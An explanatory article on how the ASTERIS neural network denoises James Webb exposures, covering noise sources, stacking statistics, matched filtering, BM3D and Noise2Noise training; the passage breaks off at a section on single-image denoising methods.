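# How ASTERIS separates faint astronomical signals from sky and thermal noise

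## What ASTERIS does and what noise it works against

ASTERIS reduces noise in astronomical images using a neural network, a program whose internal settings come from training on examples. It takes in eight exposures of the same patch of sky, aligned so that every star and galaxy falls on the same pixels in each, and returns one image. An exposure is the image from one integration, the period during which a telescope's detector collects light. Astronomers usually combine exposures by stacking, which means averaging them pixel by pixel after rejecting outlying values. The image from ASTERIS has less noise than a stack of the same eight exposures, so fainter objects stand out. Its developers applied it mostly to data from the James Webb Space Telescope, an infrared observatory in space, and found many candidates for very distant galaxies.

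The team comes mainly from the automation and astronomy departments of Tsinghua University in Beijing, with collaborators at institutes in Japan. *Deeper detection limits in astronomical imaging using self-supervised spatiotemporal denoising* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its tests. *Science* received the paper on 12 May 2025, accepted it on 28 January 2026 and published it online on 19 February. Chinese announcements give 20 February, which is in Beijing time according to BNRist's *北京信息科学与技术国家研究中心简报* (2026), the bulletin of a Tsinghua research centre.

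The name ASTERIS has two official expansions. In *Science*, Guo (2026) expands it as "Astronomical Self-supervised Transformer-based Denoising". "Self-supervised" means that the training data supply their own targets, and a transformer is a network that compares distant parts of its input with each other. Tsinghua University's announcement, *AI-Powered "ASTERIS" Model Pushes the Frontiers of Deep-Universe Exploration* (2026), expands it as "Astronomical Spatiotemporal Enhancement and Reconstruction for Image Synthesis". Only the university's version accounts for all seven letters, but the *Science* version is the better description because ASTERIS estimates what a particular set of exposures recorded, while "image synthesis" suggests a program that makes pictures up.

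Press reports also credit "computational optics", the background of Dai Qionghai, a senior author. Researchers in that field treat the optics and software as one instrument and use computation to form part of the image. According to Tsinghua University, Dai's group has mostly done this for microscopes in the life sciences. ASTERIS runs on images that existing telescopes have already taken, so it involves no new optics.

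### Magnitude, sigma and signal-to-noise ratio

Astronomers give brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which larger numbers are fainter. One magnitude is a factor of about 2.5 in flux, and five magnitudes are a factor of 100. Guo and colleagues use the AB version of the scale, which ties magnitude to physical units:

$$m_{AB} = 31.4 - 2.5\,\log_{10}(f)$$

Here $f$ is the flux density in nanojanskys. Flux density is the energy that arrives per second, per unit of collecting area and per unit of frequency. A source of 1 nanojansky has magnitude 31.4. Magnitude 31 corresponds to about 1.4 nanojanskys and magnitude 32 to about 0.6.

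Whether a telescope can detect such a source depends on the noise. If an astronomer measures the brightness of many empty spots in an image, the results scatter around zero, and the standard deviation of that scatter is called sigma (σ). A source's signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) is its measured flux divided by σ. According to *JWST Near Infrared Camera*, a guide from STScI, the institute that operates James Webb, the telescope's main near-infrared camera, NIRCam, reaches an S/N of about 10 on a point source of about 8 nanojanskys (magnitude 29.1) in some filters, with roughly 10,000 seconds of total exposure. So σ in that image is about 0.8 nanojanskys. A source of magnitude 31 would have an S/N of about 1.8 there, and one of magnitude 32 about 0.7, which is less than a typical noise fluctuation.

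An S/N of 1.8 is weak evidence of a source on its own, because noise can produce a bump in so many places in an image. If the noise in an image of 1,650 by 1,650 pixels (2.7 million in all) followed a bell curve independently in each pixel, about 62,000 pixels would exceed 2σ by chance and perhaps one would exceed 5σ. (Real sources spread over several pixels, so these are not the false-alarm rates of an actual survey.) Astronomers therefore often quote the 5σ detection limit, the magnitude of a source five times as bright as σ. Halving the required S/N from 10 to 5 moves the limit 0.75 magnitudes fainter, so the image in the example has a 5σ limit just under magnitude 30.

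### Where the noise comes from

Background is light or signal that does not come from the source, and it sets the level to which the source's signal is added. Noise is the random scatter around that level. In *How Dark the Sky*, Rigby, Lightsey and colleagues (2022) measured the James Webb telescope's background in orbit and worked out where it comes from.

Most of the sky background at the wavelengths ASTERIS works with is zodiacal light, which comes from dust in the solar system. The dust reflects sunlight at short wavelengths and gives off its own heat at long ones, with a dip in brightness between the two at around 3 micrometres (μm). The glow depends on the date and on how far the telescope points from the plane of the planets' orbits, but it is smooth across a field as small as James Webb's. Dust in our Galaxy adds a foreground that is constant in time but varies across the field, which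 makes it harder to subtract as a flat level.

James Webb also has no tube around it, so light from well outside the field of view can scatter off dust on the mirrors, or off the struts that hold the secondary mirror, and reach the detector. This stray light matters most between about 1 and 4 μm. Rigby and colleagues found about 20% less of it than models had predicted before launch, and below 5 μm it was weaker than the zodiacal light in the same field. Stray light still lengthens exposures. They had calculated for one test field that exposures could be 30 to 40% shorter at these wavelengths without it.

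The telescope's own heat also adds to the background. James Webb's mirrors sit at 35 to 55 kelvin in the shade of its sunshield, and their glow dominates the background only from about 20 μm upwards. Scattered heat from the sunshield and other warmer parts starts to contribute at somewhat shorter wavelengths. Rigby and colleagues concluded that zodiacal light is James Webb's limiting background at every wavelength below 12.5 μm. The James Webb data used for ASTERIS stop near 4.8 μm. By Planck's law, a surface at 55 kelvin is some 10^16 times fainter there than at 20 μm, so the mirrors' glow contributes essentially nothing to the images that ASTERIS cleans.

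Sky and thermal noise are much worse from the ground, because the atmosphere scatters light and glows in the infrared, and both the air and the telescope are warm. According to IRTF's *NSFCAM2 Sensitivity Limits*, a reference page for a camera on an infrared telescope in Hawaii, noise from background photons swamps the detector's own noise in the camera's two longest-wavelength filters, even in the shortest exposure of 0.4 seconds. Guo and colleagues also tested ASTERIS on images taken at about 2 μm by the ground-based Subaru telescope, which have more sky noise than the James Webb data.

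Photons arrive at random, whatever emitted them. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the actual count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$. Physicists call this variation photon noise or shot noise, and it would be present even with a perfect telescope and detector.

Detectors also add noise. Reading out the charge in a pixel introduces a random error called read noise. For NIRCam, detector noise amounts to roughly 8 or 9 electrons per pixel over 1,000 seconds of repeated readings. The electronics also drift slowly, an effect called 1/f noise because it is stronger at lower frequencies. Since the camera reads its pixels one after another, this drift gives neighbouring pixels nearly the same error and produces horizontal stripes in the image.

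There are many exposures to combine because observers split long observations into shorter pieces to limit the effect of cosmic rays. These energetic particles leave bright spots where they strike the detector, and STScI's *NIRCam Imaging Sensitivity* advises against integrations longer than about 1,000 seconds because most pixels would probably be affected after that. In one of the James Webb programmes that Guo and colleagues drew on, each exposure lasted 837.5 seconds.

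### What subtracting the background leaves behind

Observers subtract the known background level, but this does not remove the scatter around it.

Rigby and colleagues report that in the Hubble Space Telescope's deepest near-infrared images, a source of magnitude 29.1 produced about 9,000 electrons in the detector over 323,000 seconds, while the background produced about a million. Even if an astronomer knows the average background perfectly and subtracts it, the actual background at any one spot differs from that average by around $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$ electrons, and nobody can know in which direction. The source's 9,000 electrons therefore have an uncertainty of about 1,000, which gives an S/N of 9 at best. A source 2.5 magnitudes fainter would produce 900 electrons against the same uncertainty, for an S/N of about 0.9.

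The same arithmetic shows why a dark sky is worth so much. If a source delivers $s$ electrons per second and the background $b$, then after $t$ seconds

$$\frac{S}{N} \approx \frac{s\,t}{\sqrt{b\,t}} = s\,\sqrt{\frac{t}{b}}$$

as long as the source is much fainter than the background and detector noise is negligible. The time needed to reach a given S/N therefore grows in proportion to $b$: twice the background, twice the exposure. James Webb has a larger mirror than Hubble and sharper images, so less background gets mixed in with each source. Before launch, astronomers expected it to match the Hubble measurement in 9,500 seconds, with 1,600 electrons from the source against only 20,000 from the background.

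Subtraction can also leave structure behind. A smooth model of the background misses some of the unevenness in Galactic dust or stray light, and correction never perfectly removes the stripes from 1/f noise. The residue is blotchy or streaky, with neighbouring pixels too bright or too faint together, and can look much more like a faint galaxy than pixel-by-pixel scatter does.

### What "separating" signal from noise means

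The announcements of ASTERIS are easy to misread as claims that the network removes thermal radiation, though neither Tsinghua University nor China Daily quite says so. Tsinghua describes a "fog" over deep images made up of zodiacal light, diffuse light from the Milky Way and thermal radiation from the telescope, and then presents ASTERIS as the way through it. China Daily likewise writes that sky noise and the heat of telescopes obscure faint signals.

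At these wavelengths, James Webb data contain almost no telescope heat to remove. More importantly, the network has no separate model of heat, zodiacal light or the sky in general. It receives a stack of unlabelled numbers after ordinary data processing has dealt with the known causes of noise. Guo and colleagues subtract the 1/f stripes, reduce scattered-light artefacts and estimate the background with existing tools. In the field where they searched for distant galaxies, they also checked the exposures by eye and discarded 27 with conspicuous scattered light or wave-like patterns.

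Nor could the network sort the light by origin if it tried. A photon from zodiacal dust and a photon of the same wavelength from a galaxy leave the same trace in a detector. One can write the value of a pixel in exposure number $i$ as

$$x_i = s + b_i + n_i$$

where $s$ is the light from the source, $b_i$ the average background and $n_i$ the random remainder. Ordinary processing takes out most of $b_i$. The network then estimates $s$, and what it has to go on is that $s$ stays the same from one exposure to the next while $n_i$ changes. Its training rests on that difference: it learns to predict one set of noisy exposures from another set of the same field. So "separating signal from noise" means estimating the value that repeats between exposures, whatever caused the rest. Photon noise from the zodiacal light, photon noise from a warm telescope and read noise all count as "the rest", and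 the method treats them alike. A perfectly steady glow would repeat in every exposure too, which is why its removal has to happen elsewhere.

The causes of the noise still matter because a network learns the typical noise of the camera whose images it was trained on, and what it learns does not carry over to every other instrument. When Guo and colleagues applied the network trained on James Webb data to Subaru images, it reduced the noise but also produced several false sources. They attributed the false sources mainly to the extra noise and blurring from the atmosphere, and trained a separate network for Subaru.

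ASTERIS is based on the observation that part of the noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels and between exposures, so a network could in principle learn it. This is in some tension with its training, which assumes that the two sets of exposures have independent noise. Both can be roughly true if the noise has a recurring texture, such as stripes or blotches of a typical size, that appears in different places each time. Telescopes help by shifting their aim slightly between exposures, so that a flaw fixed to the detector moves relative to the stars. But if some residue appeared at the same position on the sky in both sets, the network could not learn from this training to distinguish it from a faint source.

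## How stacking exposures reduces noise, and where it stops

### From separate exposures to one image

Astronomers shift a telescope's aim slightly between exposures, a technique called dithering. A dead pixel then covers a different spot on the sky each time, and the other exposures fill the gap. Shifts of a fraction of a pixel also recover detail that coarse pixels lose, because the detector samples the same scene at points in between. A telescope blurs a point of light into a small blob, whose shape is the point spread function (PSF). Fruchter and Hook, in *Drizzle*, consider an image well sampled when the PSF is at least 2.5 pixels wide, but the wide-field pixels of Hubble's main camera at the time were as wide as the PSF in the near-infrared. Deep James Webb surveys typically use nine dithered positions.

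Next, software aligns the exposures. It finds stars and galaxies with catalogued positions in each one and works out which point on the sky each pixel covers. Because the pixels of shifted exposures do not line up, the software must also resample them, redistributing their values onto a common grid. For ASTERIS, Guo and colleagues use grid pixels 0.04 arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

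Fruchter and Hook developed a resampling method called Drizzle for the Hubble Deep Field, and the James Webb Space Telescope's standard software uses a version of it. Drizzle shrinks each input pixel to a "drop", lays the drop on the output grid and divides its value among the output pixels it overlaps. Smaller drops blur the image less, but drops that are too small leave some output pixels without data.

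A cosmic ray that adds 80σ to a pixel in one of eight exposures raises the average there by 10σ. To find such outliers, Fruchter and Hook first take the median of the aligned exposures, which a single extreme value barely changes. They map this median image back onto the pixels of each original exposure and mask any pixel that differs from the median image by more than noise can explain. They allow larger differences near sharp edges, where a slight misalignment can cause them. Finally, they check the neighbours of every masked pixel against a stricter limit.

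Sigma clipping is simpler because it just rejects values more than a chosen number of standard deviations (σ) from the centre. Guo and colleagues clip at 3σ to make the stacks they compare with ASTERIS. If σ were calculated from a pixel's own eight values, a 3σ clip would reject nothing, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation and one value among eight can never lie more than about 2.65 standard deviations from their mean. When preparing data for ASTERIS, Guo and colleagues calculate σ from the pixels of all the aligned exposures together.

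Astronomers then average the surviving values. With bell-curve noise, the median of many values scatters about 25% more than their mean, so matching the mean's precision with a median would take over 50% more exposure time. If some exposures are better than others, the average should be weighted. Zackay and Ofek (2015), in *How to coadd images?*, show that with the right weights even a poor exposure adds some sensitivity, which is lost if the exposure is discarded. Their proof assumes well-behaved noise, so it may not apply to the exposures that Guo and colleagues discarded, which had scattered light or wave-like patterns.

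### The square-root law

After background subtraction, a pixel in exposure $i$ has the value $x_i = s + n_i$, source plus noise. Let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $M$ exposures is $s$ plus the average of the noise terms. Variances of independent errors add, and dividing a sum by $M$ divides its variance by $M^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{M\sigma^2}{M^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

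The noise therefore falls to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$ while the source signal stays the same, so the S/N rises by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$, which is 2.8 for eight exposures and 13 for 168.

At a fixed S/N, the faintest detectable flux falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. In magnitudes, going from $M_1$ to $M_2$ exposures gains

$$\Delta m = 2.5\,\log_{10}\sqrt{\frac{M_2}{M_1}} = 1.25\,\log_{10}\frac{M_2}{M_1}$$

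Doubling the exposure gains 0.38 magnitudes. A full magnitude takes $10^{0.8}$, or 6.3, times the exposure.

GLIMPSE, one of the James Webb programmes behind ASTERIS, took 168 exposures of a single field through the F115W filter, which is centred at 1.15 μm. The full set totals 39 hours, while any eight exposures total less than two. Stacking all 168 should reach $1.25\,\log_{10}(168/8) = 1.65$ magnitudes deeper than stacking eight.

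Under this law, the required exposure time rises steeply at the faint end. Guo and colleagues estimate that moving James Webb's 5σ limit in F115W from magnitude 31 to 32 would raise the total exposure from 4 days to about a month. The formula gives 25 days for magnitude 32 and about 160 for magnitude 33. By the same formula, ordinary stacking would need about 50 exposures to match the gain of about one magnitude that they report for ASTERIS with eight.

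### Noise that exposures share

All this depends on the noise being independent from one exposure to the next. Suppose instead that the noise in any two exposures has a correlation $\rho$ at the same point on the sky. There are $M(M-1)$ ordered pairs of exposures, and each adds a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ to the variance of the sum:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(M-1)\rho]}{M}$$

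This equals $\rho\sigma^2 + (1-\rho)\sigma^2/M$. When $\rho$ is positive, the noise is equivalent to a component with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ that is identical in every exposure, plus an independent component with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging shrinks only the independent component, so the total variance levels off at $\rho\sigma^2$. Beyond roughly $1/\rho$ exposures, most of the remaining noise is shared.

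Some illustrative values:

| Correlation ρ | Noise with 8 exposures | Noise with 168 exposures | Noise with unlimited exposures | Gain from 8 to 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354σ | 0.077σ | 0 | 1.65 mag |
| 0.01 | 0.366σ | 0.126σ | 0.100σ | 1.16 mag |
| 0.1 | 0.461σ | 0.325σ | 0.316σ | 0.38 mag |

A 1% correlation between the noise in different exposures raises the noise in a stack of eight by only 3% above the ideal, but it makes a stack of 168 half a magnitude shallower. Even an unlimited number of exposures would reach only 1.41 magnitudes deeper than eight, which is less than the gain expected from 168 under the simple square-root law.

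An error in a calibration image applied to every exposure produces shared noise of this kind, and so does unevenness in Galactic dust that the background model misses. Dithering, which shifts the telescope's pointing slightly between exposures, helps with the calibration error but not with the dust, because the dust shifts across the detector along with the stars.

### Noise that neighbouring pixels share

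Correlation between neighbouring pixels does not slow the reduction in noise from averaging. If stripes or blotches fall in different places in each exposure, the noise at any one pixel still varies independently between exposures, so averaging still reduces it as $1/\sqrt{M}$. But averaging leaves information unused, because the stacked value of a pixel comes from that pixel alone, although its neighbours may show that it sits on a stripe.

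Guo and colleagues attribute the spatial correlation in real data to the PSF, structured background and instrumental effects. The PSF is a slightly odd inclusion. It correlates the signal by spreading a source's light over several pixels, but photons from a smooth sky arrive independently however much the optics blur them, so their noise remains uncorrelated between pixels.

Resampling also correlates the errors in neighboring pixels. Suppose it divides the error $\varepsilon$ of one input pixel equally among four output pixels. Each gets $\varepsilon/4$, and the squares of the four errors add up to only $\varepsilon^2/4$, so the image looks less noisy than it is. But the four errors have the same sign, so summing the four pixels restores the full $\varepsilon$.

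Fruchter and Hook calculated the size of this effect for many evenly spread dithers. When the drops are 0.6 times as wide as an input pixel and the output pixels are 0.5 times as wide, which are fairly typical settings, the scatter between pixels understates the noise over large areas by a factor of 1.66. An astronomer who relied on the pixel scatter would quote a detection limit for large, diffuse objects that is about 0.55 magnitudes too faint. An appendix to *WFPC2 Observations of the Hubble Deep Field-South* describes the covariance between adjacent areas as a perimeter effect, because it comes from the input pixels that straddle the border. Guo and colleagues avoid this error in their galaxy search by measuring the noise directly, from the scatter of fluxes in 10,000 small circles placed at random on empty sky.

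According to *fiDrizzle-MU* (2025), a paper on sharpening drizzled images, pixels in the interior of an image have the same correlation pattern if the dithers are regular. This pattern depends on the dithers and the Drizzle settings, so software can model or learn it.

### Smoothing and the matched filter

The simplest way to use neighbouring pixels is Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $w$ pixels, which the user chooses. If the noise is white, meaning equally strong in every pixel and uncorrelated between pixels, smoothing divides it by about $2\sqrt{\pi}\,w$. For $w = 1$ that is a factor of 3.5, the same reduction as stacking 12 or 13 times as many exposures.

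Smoothing also flattens the sources. If a source's light forms a bell curve with a standard deviation of one pixel, smoothing with $w = 1$ halves its peak. The S/N at the peak then improves by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.5, and the source becomes about 40% wider. Smoothing does more damage to images from a sharper telescope. In their comparison of methods, Guo and colleagues smooth a stack of eight James Webb exposures with $w = 1$, or 0.04 arcseconds. A bell curve of that size is 0.094 arcseconds across at half its height, while they give the telescope's PSF in this filter as about 0.036 arcseconds. If both are treated as bell curves, smoothing makes a star nearly three times as wide, and close pairs of galaxies blur together.

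So how wide should the filter be? For an isolated source of known shape in white noise, there is an exact answer. Let $f$ be the total flux of the source and $P(x)$ the fraction of it that lands in pixel $x$. Now add up the pixel values with some set of weights $h(x)$. The source contributes $f\sum hP$ to the total and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{\sum h^2}$, so

$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{f\sum hP}{\sigma\sqrt{\sum h^2}} \le \frac{f}{\sigma}\sqrt{\sum P^2}$$

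This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and its two sides are equal only if $h$ is proportional to $P$. The best weights are therefore proportional to the PSF, so pixels that receive more of the source's light get more weight. Astronomers call this the matched filter, and they apply it at every position in the image to make a map of likely sources. Zackay and Ofek also derive it from the theory of hypothesis testing. If the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), no test, linear or not, is better at detecting a point source at a given position.

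Their formulas also give the faintest source that a stack can reveal. For $M$ equal exposures and a bell-curve PSF with a standard deviation of $a$ pixels,

$$f_{\min} = \left(\frac{S}{N}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{\pi}\,a\,\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Halving the width of the PSF therefore raises S/N as much as taking four times as many exposures, which is a large part of James Webb's advantage over telescopes on the ground. A filter twice or half as wide as the PSF still reaches 80% of the best possible S/N.

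In ground-based observations, air turbulence changes the PSF from one exposure to the next. Zackay and Ofek therefore filter each exposure with its own PSF before adding the exposures together. In simulations with 20 exposures of varying sharpness, this method gave an S/N about 5% higher than one established weighting scheme did and 10% higher than another. The method offers less benefit in space, where the PSF is much steadier.

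The matched filter is standard in source-detection software, including Source Extractor, which Guo and colleagues use. Astronomers thus already use neighbouring pixels when they search a stack, so a denoiser has to improve on a well-filtered stack, which is harder than improving on a raw one. Astronomers rarely use the filtered image for anything else, because filtering blurs it and makes the noise in neighbouring pixels strongly correlated.

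Another version handles noise that is correlated between pixels. It splits the image into patterns of different scale and direction and gives less weight to patterns where the noise is strong, such as horizontal stripes. But it requires the average noise strength in each pattern, and it works best if the noise has the same properties across the image.

### BM3D and BM4D

Unlike smoothing, which applies the same weights everywhere, BM3D (block-matching and 3D filtering) adapts to the content of the image. Kostadin Dabov and colleagues published it in 2007 for ordinary images, and for years it was the standard benchmark for new denoisers.

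BM3D takes a small square patch of the image and searches the surroundings for similar patches. It groups these into a three-dimensional block and breaks the block down into simple patterns, as one might break a sound down into frequencies. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. Structure the patches share ends up in a few large coefficients, while white noise spreads thinly over all of them. The program sets the small coefficients to zero, transforms the block back and returns the cleaned patches to their places, averaging where they overlap. A second pass uses the first result to find better matches and to shrink the coefficients more gently.

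BM4D extends this to volumes by matching small cubes instead of squares, so it can treat a set of exposures as a volume with the exposure number as the third dimension. Guo and colleagues ran BM3D on a finished stack of eight exposures. They ran BM4D on the eight unstacked exposures, then averaged its output. Both programs need a noise level as a setting, and the team chose 0.05 for BM3D and 0.13 for BM4D. The ratio of 2.6 is close to $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$, the expected ratio of the noise in a single exposure to the noise in a stack of eight if the noise were independent.

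Neither method suits the faintest sources well. BM3D can average similar patches of an image almost as if they were repeated exposures, and a photograph of a brick wall contains hundreds of such patches. A faint galaxy in a mostly empty field has few counterparts, and where the noise is stronger than the galaxy, the program largely matches patches by their noise. The light of a compact source also spreads over many coefficients, each of which may be small enough for the program to discard. Stripes and blotches collect in a few large coefficients, so the program keeps them as if they were real structure.

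### What is left for a learned method

In their second paper titled *How to coadd images?* (2015), Zackay and Ofek prove that a properly weighted stack keeps all the information the exposures contain about an unchanging scene, provided that the background noise is Gaussian and uncorrelated. For equal exposures with the same PSF, that stack is essentially the plain average, so eight separate exposures contain no more information about the scene than their average. A network that takes in the exposures separately can therefore benefit from doing so only where real noise departs from these assumptions.

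Real detector noise is not perfectly Gaussian, because weak cosmic-ray hits and other glitches produce high values more often than a Gaussian distribution would. Suppose one pixel reads 0.35σ in all eight exposures, and another reads 2.8σ in one exposure and zero in the other seven. If the noise were perfectly Gaussian, they would be equally good evidence of a source. In a real detector, the second pixel is more likely to be an artefact. The stacked image can't distinguish them, because both average 0.35σ and a 3σ clip removes none of the readings.

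The matched filter also leaves some information unused, because it describes noise only by its average strength in each pattern. Those averages don't fully capture the shape of a stripe that crosses the whole detector, or of a blotch with a typical outline. If such shapes recur, a network can learn to recognise them from many examples, even if nobody has written a formula for them.

A trained network also uses information from outside the exposures it is cleaning. BM3D uses only the image it is denoising, and the matched filter adds only the PSF. Guo and colleagues state that in their tests on real data, ASTERIS used statistical information from its training fields as well as the eight exposures. Information about how faint galaxies and camera noise usually look can make an estimate more accurate than the exposures alone would allow, as long as the new field resembles the training fields.

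## How a network can learn to remove noise without clean images

### Why clean examples are scarce in astronomy

The most direct way to train a denoiser is supervised training, which pairs each noisy image with a clean image of the same scene, called the target. The network produces an output from the noisy image, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the target. Training changes the network's settings in small steps to lower the loss.

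No telescope has ever taken a clean image, because every exposure contains photon noise. One substitute is to simulate a clean patch of sky and add artificial noise to it, but the network then learns to remove the simulated noise, which may differ from the real kind. In *AstroSURE*, Vaheb, Fabbro and Draper (2026) trained one network on images with simple noise (photon noise plus bell-curve noise) and another on images with a detailed model of telescope noise, then applied both to images with the detailed noise. The noisy images had a mean squared error of 189. The network trained on simple noise reduced it to 111, and the one trained on detailed noise reduced it to 2.45. Detection differed much less, with the first network finding 77% of the simulated objects and the second 80%. Both noise models were simulations, and the noise in a real telescope may differ from either.

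The other substitute is a deep stack, used as the target for a shallow one. This takes a lot of telescope time. GLIMPSE's 39 hours in one filter yield a single target for one field, and that target still contains noise. Vaheb and colleagues add that stacking can introduce artefacts. If these are in the targets, the network learns to reproduce them.

### Why a noisy target works

Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Noise2Noise* that a network can learn to remove noise even when the target images it trains on are as noisy as the inputs. They tested this on photographs, computer graphics and brain scans.

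Let $x$ be the noisy input, $f(x)$ the network's output and $s$ the true signal. The target is a second noisy image of the same scene, $y = s + n'$. If the loss is the squared error, its average over all training examples (written $\mathbb{E}$) is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-s)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-s)\,n'\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[n'^2\big]$$

The first term on the right is the loss that a clean target would give. The last is the variance of the target's noise, which the network cannot change. The middle term is zero if $n'$ has zero mean and is independent of the input's noise, because positive and negative values of $n'$ then cancel for any given input and signal. A noisy target therefore only adds a constant to the loss, and the same settings minimise the loss with either target.

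The noise doesn't have to follow a bell curve or be equally strong everywhere. Photon noise, for example, is stronger on bright sources but still averages to zero, so it meets the condition. The noise can also be correlated between neighbouring pixels. When Lehtinen and colleagues blurred the noise so that nearby pixels had similar errors, training took longer, but the final quality was within 0.1 decibels of the result for uncorrelated noise, a negligible difference.

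Anything that shifts the average of the target, however, causes trouble. Lehtinen and colleagues give the example of saturation. If a camera cuts off values above some maximum, the noisy images are too dark on average and the network learns the darker value. ASTERIS trains only on values below 3σ, so its targets are cut off as well. This has little effect on faint sources. If a source adds 0.3σ to a pixel in each exposure and values above 3σ are dropped, the average loses about 2% of the source's flux.

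The noise in the targets averages out only over many examples. Lehtinen and colleagues show that the squared error it causes is inversely proportional to the amount of training data, where every pixel counts as a sample if the errors are uncorrelated. Noisy targets therefore require more data, but they can be worth using because they are much easier to collect. In one experiment limited to 2,000 noisy pictures, training on two pictures of each of 1,000 scenes gave a better denoiser than training on 20 pictures of each of 100 scenes, with 19 of the 20 averaged into a nearly clean target.

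### Mean and median

Many different skies could have produced the same noisy input, and the network has to give one answer for all of them. Lehtinen and colleagues compare this to estimating the temperature of a room from several unreliable readings. The number with the smallest average squared distance from the readings is their mean. In the same way, a network trained with squared error learns the mean of all the signals that could lie behind an input, weighted by how often each occurs in the training data:

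$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[s \mid x]$$

The "expected signal" is an average of the possible signals, and it can look unlike any of them. For example, if the noise leaves it unclear which of two neighbouring pixels a star is centred on, the network outputs a fainter star smeared over both.

With absolute error, the network learns the median of the targets instead, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. Lehtinen and colleagues showed this by printing random text over both the input and the target photographs. With squared error, the network's output shifted towards the average colour of the text. With absolute error, the network recovered the original colours, because each pixel was usually free of text. Cosmic-ray hits similarly leave most pixels in an exposure unaffected.

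The constant-offset argument does not apply to absolute error. The median of a signal plus noise can differ from the median of the signal alone, so a noisy target can change what the network learns. ASTERIS uses both squared and absolute error in its loss.

### What happens to a faint source

Suppose that 1% of pixels contain a source of flux 3, the rest are empty, and the noise follows a bell curve with σ = 1. A network sees a single reading $r$ and has to estimate the flux. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the pixel contains a source are

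$$\frac{P(\text{source}\mid r)}{P(\text{empty}\mid r)} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\cdot\frac{e^{-(r-3)^2/2}}{e^{-r^2/2}} = \frac{e^{\,3r-4.5}}{99}$$

At $r = 3$ the odds are 0.91 to 1, which is a probability of 48%. A reading of exactly 3 is much more typical of a source than of an empty pixel, but empty pixels are 99 times as common. The expected signal is 3 × 0.48, or about 1.4. The same calculation for other readings gives:

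| Reading | Probability of a source | Mean (squared error) | Median, noisy target | Median, clean target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 48% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 95% | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3 |

The scatter on empty pixels falls from 1 to about 0.1, so the background becomes almost flat. Marginal sources also become fainter. For a real source of flux 3, the output averages only about 1.5 over all the readings the source can produce. The missing flux is still in the image, as small positive values spread over the empty pixels, mostly where the noise happened to be high.

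The training is not at fault. The expected signal has a mean squared error of about 0.05, compared with 1 for the raw readings, and no other estimate based on the same reading has a lower error. But a completely blank image would have an error of only 0.09, because so few pixels contain any signal. An image-wide error score is therefore a poor measure of how well faint sources are recovered.

How much the network dims a source also depends on the training data. If 10% of pixels contained sources instead of 1%, a reading of 3 would become 2.7. A network trained on crowded fields would therefore leave more flux in the same marginal bump than one trained on empty fields.

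A real source covers several pixels, so a network that looks at the surroundings has more evidence than a single pixel's reading provides. Averaging eight exposures also helps, because it reduces the noise to 0.35, and a source of flux 3 then hardly shrinks. But a source of flux 1.06 now has the same signal-to-noise ratio that the source of flux 3 had in one exposure, so the shrinkage now sets in 1.1 magnitudes fainter. The effect on source detection depends on where the threshold lies relative to the flattened background.

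### Noise that the input and the target share

If both images contain the same unwanted pattern $c$, the input is $s + c + n$ and the target is $s + c + n'$, so the network learns the expected value of $s + c$. Nothing in the training data distinguishes $s$ from $c$, so more data of the same kind would not help.

Partial correlation does partial damage. Take a patch of empty sky, with the average of eight exposures as the input and the average of another eight as the target. If the noise in any two exposures has a correlation $\rho$, and the noise follows a bell curve, the best prediction of a target pixel from the same pixel in the input is the input value multiplied by

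$$\frac{8\rho}{1+7\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0$, the network keeps none of each fluctuation and learns to output a flat background. With a correlation of 1% it keeps 7.5% of each fluctuation, and with 10% it keeps 47%. It could keep more of a shared pattern that has a recognisable shape, because it can use neighbouring pixels to distinguish the pattern from the independent noise.

Leftover background, such as uneven Galactic dust, could appear in both the input and target exposures. Guo and colleagues subtract the median from each training pair, which removes a uniform offset across a patch about 5 arcseconds wide but not structure within the patch. Flaws fixed to the detector could also appear in both, even with dithering. If a survey cycles through the same few positions, a flaw returns to the same spots on the sky in each cycle, so an input exposure and a target exposure can share it however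 randomly the exposures are divided.

The simulations by Vaheb and colleagues seem to show a related failure, in which the noise in the targets does not average to zero. With simple noise, a network trained on noisy targets did almost as well as one trained on clean targets, with mean squared errors of 30.9 and 29.7. With the detailed noise model, the error was 106 for noisy targets and 2.45 for clean ones. The typical error per pixel less than doubled, from 0.77 with clean targets to 1.42 with noisy ones, so a small number of pixels must account for most of the difference. Vaheb and colleagues don't explain the gap, but they say that the detailed noise violates the zero-mean assumption. If the simulated detector distorts bright pixels in the same way every time, a network trained on clean targets learns to correct the distortion, while one trained on noisy targets learns to keep it. Detection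 barely changed (79% against 80%), which is consistent with the errors being concentrated in objects that are easy to find anyway.

### Making a pair from one image

Two aligned images of the same scene are often impractical to obtain, especially in biomedical imaging, according to *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025). Several methods therefore take both the input and the target from a single image.

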